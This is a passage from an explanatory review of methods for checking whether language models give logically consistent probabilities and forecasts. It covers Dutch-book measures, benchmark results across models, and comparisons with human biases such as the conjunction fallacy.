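where $m$ is the pull of the word "yes" and $s$ is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other. Take $m = -0.2$ and $s = 0.2$, a model that leans towards "no". If it has no preference between the two courses, it recommends the action 27% of the time when that requires a "yes" and 73% of the time when it requires a "no". If it fully favours the action, the figures are 98% and nearly 100%. A set of easy dilemmas would therefore make almost any model look consistent. The order of answer options has a similar effect, tipping decisions that were already close.

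Huang also let the models answer in their own words, and had two other models classify the decisions. The models committed to one course of action in 97.5% of their replies, and the classifiers never disagreed about which one. These decisions correlated strongly with the numerical ratings, typically at 0.87. Much of the contradiction therefore seems to come from requiring one-word answers. But these prompts described both courses of action and asked the model to choose. A worried employee is more likely to ask only "Should I keep quiet?", and the free-text test doesn't show whether a model would give the same advice to that employee as to one who asked about speaking up.

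## How do automated checks find contradictory probabilities?

Huang showed that models contradict themselves about moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. The same kind of test works for forecasts, whose answers nobody knows yet. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team that goes out in the group stage can't win. If it gives 40% instead, we can tell before the first match that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

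### Checking answers without knowing the truth

The World Cup example comes from Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, who turned the idea into a general method. A *consistency check* is a set of logically related questions whose answers must satisfy a known rule. If the questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ stand in some relation $R$, then their correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ must stand in a relation $S$:

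$$R(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; S(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

The tester needs to know $R$ and $S$ but not the correct answers. If the model's answers break $S$, at least one answer is wrong.

When two forecasts contradict each other, the check doesn't show which one is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. But if the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

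Fluri and colleagues first tried the method on chess, where programs play better than any human, so people can't check their ratings of individual positions. The program Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In a position without pawns or castling, turning or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the program's ratings of the original and the turned or mirrored board differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Even a beginner can recognise the larger differences as mistakes.

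They then tested two OpenAI models on forecasts. The table shows how often each model's answers scored above 0.2 on a scale of inconsistency from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Example | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Over half the US Senate will be women" and "half or less will be" must add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question about banana exports must get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
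| Monotonicity | The forecast 100-metre world record can't get slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | $p(A \mid B)\,p(B)$ must equal $p(B \mid A)\,p(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are long out of date. The last row also looks worse than it should next to the others because the rules weren't scored in a common unit. The score for Bayes' rule was the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 was enough to reach 0.2, whereas two opposite forecasts had to add up to 20 percentage points more or less than 100%.

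### Building the questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, provided such a unit and automated the rest of the work. Their system has five steps:

1. **Collect base questions.** Some come from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model writes others from news articles. Each has a yes-or-no answer, a deadline and detailed rules for deciding the outcome.
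2. **Build related questions.** GPT-4o might take a question about whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy before 2028 and one about a US law on AI in energy management, and write a third about whether both will happen. Random pairs can produce odd questions, such as how much SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows. A language model therefore rates 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the system keeps the best 200 for each rule.
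3. **Verify the relation.** Another call to a language model rejects sets that don't fit the rule, for example because the supposed negation isn't a true negation.
4. **Ask each question separately.** The forecaster never sees its other answers.
5. **Score the set.** A formula turns the forecasts into a measure of how badly they conflict.

The system has ten rules. Six of them are below, where $p(A)$ is the probability that the forecaster gives to $A$.

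| Rule | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | $p(A) + p(\text{not } A) = 1$ |
| Paraphrase | $p(A) = p(B)$ if $A$ and $B$ mean the same |
| Consequence | $p(A) \le p(B)$ if $A$ implies $B$ |
| Conjunction | $\max(p(A)+p(B)-1,\,0) \le p(A \text{ and } B) \le \min(p(A),\,p(B))$ |
| Conditional probability | $p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(A \text{ and } B)$ |
| Total probability | $p(A) = p(A \mid B)\,p(B) + p(A \mid \text{not } B)\,(1-p(B))$ |

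If a model assigns the Canadian policy a 70% chance and the American law a 60% chance, then under the conjunction rule the chance of both happening must be between 30% and 60%. If the model also assigns the American law an 80% chance once Canada has acted, then under the conditional rule that chance must be exactly 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. Potash tested the total probability rule with careful and careless news sources.

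Current models write such questions quite reliably. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write related questions for a set of 2026 forecasts and used another model call to judge them. The judge approved 1,580 of 1,581 negations, but only 369 of 404 attempts to divide the possibilities into three or more outcomes that don't overlap. The researchers read 50 approved sets of each type and found no mistakes, which gives 95% confidence that less than 6% of the approved sets of each type were bad. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for outcomes of an existing forecasting question that imply one another, so its checks need no new questions.

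### What a bettor could win

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, placed at someone's stated probabilities, that makes them lose money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. This guaranteed loss can therefore measure how incoherent a model's probabilities are.

A model might give an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. Suppose it will buy or sell tickets that pay 1 if the event happens at a price of 0.5, and tickets that pay 1 if it doesn't at 0.6. A bettor who sells the model half a ticket of each kind receives 0.25 + 0.30, or 0.55. Exactly one kind pays out, so the bettor pays the model 0.50 and keeps 0.05 whether or not the event happens.

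Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee with stakes of at most one unit in total:

$$\ell = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

Here $b_i$ is the number of tickets the bettor buys on event $i$ (negative if the bettor sells them), $p_i$ is the model's probability for that event, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. For an event and its negation with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the formula reduces to $|p+q-1|/2$. The profit also equals the size of the smallest correction that would make the probabilities coherent, where a correction's size is the largest change to any single probability. In the example, 0.5 and 0.6 become 0.45 and 0.55, so each changes by 0.05.

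Without a limit on the stakes, the bettor could win any amount by repeating the bet. Paleka and colleagues solve this problem differently, with an imaginary bookmaker who changes the price as the bettor trades. Moving the price of an event from $p$ to $x$ earns $\log x - \log p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-x) - \log(1-p)$ if it doesn't. A bettor who moves the two prices to the coherent values $x$ and $1-x$ earns

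$$\begin{aligned} 2\log x - \log p - \log(1-q) \quad & \text{if the event happens,} \\ 2\log(1-x) - \log(1-p) - \log q \quad & \text{if it doesn't.} \end{aligned}$$

Raising $x$ increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. This happens at

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{(1-p)q}},$$

and putting this $x$ back into either line gives

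$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

For 0.5 and 0.6, $x$ is about 0.45 and $V$ is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if $V$ is 0.01 or more, so this pair narrowly fails.

Now suppose the model assigns probability 0.89 to the event and 0.01 to its negation. These add up to 0.90, so the bettor buys half a ticket of each kind for 0.45 in total and collects 0.50. The guaranteed profit is again 0.05, but $V$ is about 0.057, more than five times as large as before.

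The measures differ because the first uses only the gap in percentage points, while the second also depends on the ratio. In the first pair, the model gives the event a probability of 50%, which implies 50% for its negation, but it gives the negation 60%. In the second, it gives the event 89%, which implies 11% for the negation, but it gives the negation 1%. Both gaps are ten points, but in the second pair one probability for the negation is also eleven times the other. That ratio would matter a great deal to someone buying insurance against the event not happening, because a fair premium based on one answer would be eleven times the premium based on the other. Someone making small bets at fixed stakes would lose the same amount from either contradiction.

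Paleka and colleagues also have a statistical measure, which asks whether the gap is larger than one would expect from a forecaster who estimates each probability by simulating the future 400 times. For a negation pair it is

$$\frac{|p+q-1|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}},$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Simulated frequencies vary most around 50%, so a gap of ten points is less surprising there. The two pairs score 0.14 and 0.30, and the check fails above 0.129.

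### Checking a whole set at once

A model's probabilities can pass every check on pairs of events and still be incoherent. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 50% chance of winning the same seat, and any two of them a 0% chance of both winning. Each pair satisfies the conjunction rule, but the three candidates' chances add up to 150%.

A model can get better at following one rule while getting worse at another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training improved a small model on most of Paleka and colleagues' rules but made it worse at negation.

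Software can check a model's probabilities without a chosen list of rules by searching all possible bets for a combination that guarantees a profit against the model. If one exists, the probabilities contradict each other. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that de Finetti's theorem also proves the converse. If no such combination exists, some coherent set of beliefs fits all the answers, so no further test of the same answers can find a contradiction. The search is fast because it is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. A model that passes could still fail when asked more questions.

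Andrews and Sarkar applied the search to share prices. For each of 100 pairs of a company and a date from late 2025, they showed each model the share's previous 60 daily returns (percentage changes in price) without naming the company. The next day's return could fall into one of four ranges, which combine into 14 events, such as "in the lowest range" or "in either of the middle two". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation. In one case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. If ticket prices matched these probabilities, a bettor could buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range, sell a third of a ticket on the combined range, and make 0.011 whatever happened.

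Among 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the answers coherent would require changing at least one probability by an average of about 0.2 percentage points for the first model and 20 points for the second. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit.

The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers had picked because it seemed unusually coherent in early trials. It was less coherent when asked about two days or two companies together. Adding questions can never lower the measured incoherence, so the researchers also compared sets with the same number of questions. The average profit was still higher when the questions were more closely linked, by 0.001 for two companies and 0.002 for two days.

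Incoherence also rose when the user made remarks that should have made no difference. It rose when the user mentioned a phone battery at 70%, and rose much more when the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of "around 70%". The worst of these remarks increased incoherence about tenfold. A remark could cause this by affecting every answer in the same way. For instance, if it pulls all the forecasts towards 70%, the forecasts for an event and its negation will add up to more than 100%.

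When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared, but people who ask only one question each wouldn't benefit from this. Whether a check should ask questions together or separately therefore depends on how people will use the forecasts.

### Separating noise from lasting contradiction

Repeating the same question is the simplest way to estimate how much of a measured contradiction comes from random variation between runs. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each question four times in the same words, instead of in four paraphrases, and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the strong violations. For GPT-OSS-120B, averaging five runs reduced incoherence only slightly, because 95% of the answers were the same every time.

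Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, calculate how much contradiction random variation alone would produce. They asked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, whether a label applied to a passage and whether it did *not* apply, and repeated both questions. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the sums of the two probabilities on the first and second rounds, the *noise floor* is the average of

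$$\frac{|t_1 - t_2|}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Each sum contains its own random error, so the difference between two sums varies $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as either sum, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ corrects for this. Jev's noise floor was 0.013, but its sums differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, so most of the contradiction did not come from random error.

Potash varied the wording of each question, because repeating the same wording can't reveal its effects, and subtracted $\sigma^2/3$ to correct for the noise left in an average over three wordings. Suppose the gaps between a model's direct answer and its implied answer under three wordings are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. Their average is 0.2, whose square is 0.04. Their variance is 0.09, a third of which is 0.03. Subtracting 0.03 from 0.04 leaves 0.01, and its square root, 0.1, is the estimate of the lasting contradiction, half the plain average. An estimate from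 one question is very rough, so Potash averaged over many questions before taking the square root.

Potash's three wordings were "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". These differ only slightly, so a contradiction that appears with all three might not appear with a very different wording.

### How a check can mislead

**The questions may not be related as the tester thinks.** "A Republican will win" is not the negation of "a Democrat will win". A model that gives them 48% and 47% may be leaving 5% for other candidates, but a check that treats them as negations would report a contradiction. Grammar can also affect the results. One of the labels in Li and colleagues' study was "contradiction", so the model had to judge whether something was "not contradiction", which is close to a double negative. When they repeated the analysis without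 this label and a similar one, the open model Qwen3.8-27B did even worse on the remaining questions, so double negatives were not the main problem.

The method used to read a model's probabilities may distort them. When Li and colleagues took Qwen's probabilities from its first token, "yes" or "no", the sum for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. When Qwen wrote its probabilities out, the average difference was 0.122. The token probabilities usually added up to less than 1, while the written ones added up to slightly more than 1 on average. A single figure for Qwen's incoherence would therefore reflect the method as well as the model.

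**Confident answers leave little room for contradiction.** If a model answers 99% and 2% to opposite questions, its answers add up to 101%, only one point too high. A model that is confidently wrong can score just as well. Potash avoided this problem by using only questions whose true probabilities lay between 10% and 90%. Li and colleagues compared Jev and Qwen on pairs where both gave the original statement a similar probability. The average violation was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's token probabilities. This difference was as large as in the full set, so Jev's advantage did not come from being more confident.

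**A coherent model may be useless.** Paleka and colleagues note that a model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and total probability rules. It would fail the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. But no check can catch the forecaster that Andrews and Sarkar imagine, who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, because these beliefs are absurd but perfectly consistent with each other.

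A forecaster that searches the web is also harder to check, because two related questions can bring up different articles. Its forecasts may then conflict even if each is reasonable given what it read. Fluri and colleagues also warn that their method doesn't suit forecasts that affect the outcome, such as a forecast of a shortage that leads a government to prevent the shortage.

### Do consistent forecasters predict better?

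If more consistent forecasters are also more accurate, a consistency check can give an indication of how good a forecaster is years before anyone knows the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues tested this on events that had already happened but were too recent to be in the models' training data. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table shows the correlation between forecasters' Brier scores and their violations of each rule, using the logarithmic measure.

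| Rule | 242 questions from forecasting sites | 1,000 questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only the conditional rule reached a correlation of 0.9, and only on one set of questions. A three-event version of it had correlations of 0.69 to 0.78 across both sets and both of the study's measures. Negation, the simplest rule, was a poor predictor of accuracy. On the news questions, forecasters that broke it more were slightly more accurate on average.

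The evidence comes from a small group of forecasters, several of which were the same model with and without written reasoning. Paleka and colleagues excluded any that did worse than always answering 50%. They acknowledge that part of the correlation probably arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. But general ability, measured by errors on the MMLU exam questions, predicted accuracy less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Adjusting forecasts to satisfy some of the rules did not reliably improve them, so consistency alone does not seem to produce accuracy.

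Andrews and Sarkar found a closer match among their 15 models, with a correlation of 0.91 between the coherence and accuracy rankings. However, the Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216, and they could clearly separate only 32 of the 105 pairs of models by accuracy, compared with 101 by coherence. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes during training.

Consistency checks can also help identify which of a model's answers to distrust. In each of the seven models that Potash tested, larger contradictions tended to come with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Arithmetic guarantees part of this relationship, because if a model's direct answer is far from the answer that its other probabilities imply, at least one of the two must be far from the truth. Which answer is more accurate depends on the model. In the most contradictory cases, the implied answer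 was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

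## How coherent are current models' probabilities, and do they err as people do?

The best current models come close to obeying the rules of probability, while others break them by wide margins. People are incoherent too, so comparing models with them means looking at the pattern of errors, including which rules a model breaks and in which direction.

### Seven models and a hidden cause

Potash ran the comparison of direct and implied probabilities in October 2026. Each question included records from which the model had to infer something hidden, such as whether a newspaper is careful or which of three faults a pump has. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the invented *Vigoum Gazette* reports that it won't. On the evidence given, the *Gazette* has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the paper is careful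 and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so its overall chance of closing is 30.7%. The models estimated each of these probabilities in a separate conversation.

The table gives the gaps in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Persistent gap clearly above zero? | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | 400 |
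| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | No | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | Yes | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | No | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | Yes | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | No | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | Yes | 1,100 |

The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Both were clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku. Ninety comparisons per model were too few to distinguish most of the others.

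DeepSeek was almost perfectly coherent on most questions and far off on a few. Its persistent gap, the part that survived rewording, was larger than its average gap because the persistent measure uses squares, which give large contradictions more weight. In most of the models, the persistent gaps differed in direction from question to question, so a developer couldn't remove them by lowering every direct answer by the same amount.

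No model's average gap exceeded 0.055 when the records stated every probability and the question was a short calculation. The gaps were larger when the records used phrases such as "almost always correct" instead of numbers, and largest when the question also combined several claims. With these verbal descriptions, Gemini's gap was 0.08 and Haiku's was 0.11 on questions about pump faults, compared with 0.64 and 0.80 on questions about linked claims.

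DeepSeek and GLM each made one error whose cause is easy to see. One question asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if it was charged slowly, whichever production line it came from. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, which is exactly the success rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. But most of those came from the older production line, where slow charging worked better. The right answer was 60.5%, which DeepSeek's own answers to the other questions implied. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging.

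Longer reasoning did not predict coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, though they differ from the others in many other ways. Potash therefore compared three wordings of the same question within each model, and the wording that led to more reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less coherent. All seven models reasoned before answering, so the results don't show what would happen without any reasoning.

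The size of a gap was a better guide to reliability. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the gap was 0.1 or less. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* reports a similar link in people, although most earlier studies found none.

### One model, two readouts

The two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B fail in different ways and to different degrees. Li and colleagues tested Qwen and Jev on 160 short texts with three possible labels each, giving 480 pairs of a label and its negation. For most of the texts, the task was to decide whether one statement followed from another ("entailment"), contradicted it, or did neither.

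| | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, written probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with "yes" favoured both times | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" favoured both times | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Judged by its token probabilities, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 41% of the pairs. The average probability was 11% for "the label is entailment" and 42% for "the label is not entailment", which leaves 47% unaccounted for. When Qwen wrote out its probabilities, it more often accepted both.

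Part of the incoherence therefore comes from how the probabilities were read out, but the token result isn't just a measurement error. The prompt asked for one word, and software that always picks the likelier answer would have replied "no" both times in those 196 pairs. A program that relies on Qwen's one-word answers would run into these contradictions. The written probabilities look more like verdicts than careful estimates, since 70% of them were either 0.05 or 0.95.

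Li and colleagues tested only one language model, Qwen, with its reasoning turned off, so their figures can't be compared with Potash's. Written probabilities are fairer for comparing models with people, because psychologists also ask people to state a number.

### Rules that models break and rules they keep

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure in 60 everyday situations, such as a student preparing for an exam. The two should add up to 100%. On average, they added up to more for 14 of the models, by 10.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. They fell short for the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 5.1 and 7.7 points. When the situation stated the probability, every model repeated it.

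Cho and Koshiyama's score adds the probabilities a model gives to success and failure, then subtracts 100. They interpret a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism, but the score can't distinguish the two. A model that gives success 70% and failure 45% gets the same +15 as one that gives success 45% and failure 70%. GPT-5.4-mini had one of the highest scores because it put both success and failure above 50% on average. The results are still good evidence that the models break the rule that the probabilities of an event and its complement must add up to 100%.

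The direction of this error depended on training. Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with the chat versions made from them. Chat training lowered the sum in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models. The sum fell from 116.1 to 102.1 for Qwen3-8B and rose from 93.6 to 118.7 for Llama-3.2-3B.

They also tested five models on two other rules. One is that the chance of two events both happening can't exceed the chance of either one. In English, the models broke this rule in 0% to 10% of cases. The other is that an estimate should keep moving in the same direction as evidence for one side accumulates. For example, if each new fact about a startup is better news, its estimated chance of success shouldn't fall. The models' estimates moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of these comparisons in English, and Gemini Flash 3's did so in 47% in Japanese.

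Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training corrects a one-step rule more easily than consistent updating over several steps. The one-step rule is also the subject of a famous puzzle, which probably appears many times in the models' training data. But the updating rule is not a law of probability in the same sense, because it depends on the researchers' judgment that each fact is better news than the last. Where two steps differ only a little, a small error can reverse their order. Cho and Koshiyama did not give the questions to people, so the rates don't show whether people would do better.

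### How people's probabilities go wrong

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave people a description of a woman called Linda that fits the stereotype of a feminist, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But according to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), 85% of the people in one version of the original experiment chose it. This error is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

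Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in *Support Theory* (1994) that people's probabilities for two competing explanations add up to about 100%, but those for three or more add up to more. Spelling out what an event includes also tends to make it seem more likely.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people reason by the rules of probability, but with random noise. Suppose someone judges how likely an event is by recalling past cases, and misremembers each case with probability $d$, counting a "yes" as a "no" or the reverse. An event with probability $p$ then gets an average estimate of

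$$(1-2d)\,p + d,$$

which pulls every answer towards 50%. If $d$ is 0.1, an event with a 60% chance gets 58% and its complement gets 42%, so the two still add up to 100%. But three possible causes of a fault with chances of 60%, 30% and 10% get 58%, 34% and 18%, which add up to 110%. One simple assumption therefore produces both halves of the pattern in support theory.

The account can also produce the conjunction fallacy. Suppose Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4% chance of being a feminist bank teller. With $d$ at 0.1, the average estimates are 14.0% and 13.2%, so close that random variation would often reverse them. But the account can explain why more than half of people make the error only if judgments about two things at once are noisier. If $d$ is 0.15 for the feminist bank teller, that average estimate rises to 17.8%, above the 14.0% for the bank teller.

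In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) offer a different explanation for the same pull towards 50%. They propose that people imagine or remember a few cases and then adjust for having so few. Suppose someone remembers a single throw at a coconut shy, which hit the coconut and knocked it off. If they add one imaginary case to each side of the count, they estimate a 2/3 chance of hitting the coconut, a 2/3 chance of hitting it and knocking it off, and a 1/3 chance of hitting it without knocking it off. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. Although these estimates are incoherent, they are more sensible than certainty based on one throw.

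For simple events, the two accounts predict identical averages. With $N$ remembered cases and $\beta$ imaginary cases on each side, the adjustment has the same effect as misremembering with probability

$$d = \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

Eight remembered cases and one imaginary case on each side give $d = 0.1$, as in the example above.

However, Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, found that people were generally coherent more often than chance would predict, except on material designed to produce the conjunction fallacy. People can also violate the rule that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 100%. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* cites an earlier experiment in which people's totals averaged about 92%.

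### Human patterns in models' answers

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pull towards 50% in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and combined the answers into sums that should come to zero. One of these is

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

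If every answer contains the same pull, this sum has one $d$ left over. Sums with as many plus signs as minus signs should average zero, and sums with two extra plus signs should average $2d$. People's answers follow this pattern, and so did those of all four models. The larger models in each family deviated less.

When the researchers repeated a question, the answers varied most for events that a model put near 50%, as people's answers do.

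Neither result is strong evidence that models and people share a mechanism. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answered 50% to everything would produce a similar pattern in the sums. And answers that average 2% have little room to vary on a scale that stops at zero, whatever produces them. The tests show that the models' answers lean towards the middle, which is only one part of the theories of human judgment. Zhu and Griffiths suspect that next-token training is responsible, because under certain assumptions it amounts to the kind of inference that Zhu and colleagues attribute to people. They admit that one of these assumptions may not hold for individual tokens, and they did not compare models trained in different ways.

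One of three labels always applied, so Jev's average probability for a single label should have been 33.3%. It was 38.0%, so the three probabilities for a text added up to 114% on average. Support theory predicts that people's probabilities will also add up to more than 100%. A pull with $d$ at 0.14 would explain Jev's average. The same pull predicts an average of 62.0% when the question is whether *either* of the other two labels applies, and Jev's average was 62.4%. It also predicts 62.0% when the question is whether the label does *not* apply, but Jev's average was 67.4%, so the theory of human judgment fits Jev's averages well except when the question contains the word "not".

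Qwen's token probabilities don't fit support theory, because they added up to only 71% across the three labels, the reverse of the human pattern. The theory also predicts that "either of the other two labels" should seem likelier than "not this label", because it spells out the possibilities. Instead, its probability was 5 points lower in Jev and 6 points lower in Qwen's token probabilities. This second result is weaker evidence of a difference from people, because *The samplr package* describes experiments in which people gave lower probabilities when a question listed unlikely examples.

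The linked claims in Potash's test closely resemble the Linda problem, because the final claim is true only if all its parts are. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers were too high compared with their own answers about the parts, as one would expect from a conjunction fallacy, but Gemini's were too low. If all three models had copied the fallacy from people, Gemini's answers should have been too high as well.

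### GPT-5 and 553 people

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 a task that 553 Americans had done shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person had given 78 answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, judging how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states, alone and in combination. The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each person, with the same instructions, and told it to answer as someone of that person's age, gender, education and home state.

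| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Trump winning the same state: average distance from 100% | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| The four possible results in two states: average distance from 100% | 125 points | 0.1 points |
| "Both" judged likelier than at least one part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these errors where "both" exceeded each part | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "Either" judged less likely than at least one part | 57.5% | 18.7% |
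| Share of these errors where "either" fell below each part | 39.9% | 0.5% |

The people were very incoherent. Someone who answered 50% to all four possible results in two states would give probabilities that add up to 200%, which is 100 points too high. The average person was 125 points off, so a pull towards 50% can't by itself explain the error.

GPT-5's near-perfect scores on complements don't show that it would be as coherent across separate conversations, because it could see its seven most recent answers. The questions about single states came first and there were only six, so its earlier answers to them were still visible. If GPT-5 had just given Biden a 32% chance in Ohio, it could get Trump's chance by subtraction. Potash and Li and colleagues ruled this out by asking each question separately. The comparison with people is still reasonably fair, because people also got the related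 questions close together and contradicted themselves anyway. GPT-5 could also reason before each answer, although the instructions asked for first impressions.

GPT-5 almost never judged two events happening together to be more likely than either event alone. Imannezhad and colleagues see this as a difference in kind and compare it to a theory of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum physics. In that theory, considering one event changes how a person judges the next, so the person can judge the pair more likely than the less likely event, but never more likely than the other.

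Small errors could produce the same result. On average, GPT-5 gave Trump about a 91% chance of winning Missouri and a 68% chance of winning Ohio. His chance of winning both could be only slightly below 68%, so an answer a few points too high would exceed the Ohio figure. An answer would have to be more than 23 points too high to exceed the Missouri figure as well. A model with small errors would therefore make many errors of the milder kind and almost none of the other, so the pattern doesn't require a special theory.

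Imannezhad and colleagues' other main evidence is that runs with more errors about "both" also had more errors about "either", with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people. But each run covered one of two sets of states, and the set strongly affected both error rates, so combining the two sets could account for part of the correlation. They also acknowledge that the correlation may arise because GPT-5's error rates were so low.

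GPT-5 probably knew who had won in 2020, which might have helped. The researchers therefore repeated the test for 100 of the simulated people, using the 2028 election and unnamed candidates. The error rates were lower still, at 12.9% for "both" and 14.7% for "either".

### Is there a human analogue?

People also give contradictory probabilities. On the one task here that both people and a current model, GPT-5, did, people contradicted themselves far more. People may still contradict themselves much less than the models with the largest contradictions, but that hasn't been tested.

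It is more plausible that models differ from people in the pattern of their errors. People's probabilities for an event and its complement usually add up to roughly 100%, at least in simple tasks, while Llama 3.3-70B's added up to 113% in Cho and Koshiyama's test. That failure could be peculiar to models, or people might also go wrong in the same situations. Gemini's low estimates for linked claims also differ from the usual human error, but they come from few questions.

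Qwen's tendency to reject both a statement and its negation is the best candidate for an error that people don't share, though it occurs in one readout of one model. A direct comparison with people would be easy to run. For most of the texts, 100 people had already chosen which of the three labels applied, but they weren't asked whether a label did *not* apply.

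## How can one tell a model's own inconsistency from one copied from people?

If people turned out to reject both a statement and its negation as often as Qwen did, Qwen might have learned the habit from them, or it might have acquired it for reasons of its own. If people never did this, Qwen could still have picked it up from some pattern in what they write. Asking people the same questions therefore settles only part of the matter, and researchers can combine it with other tests:

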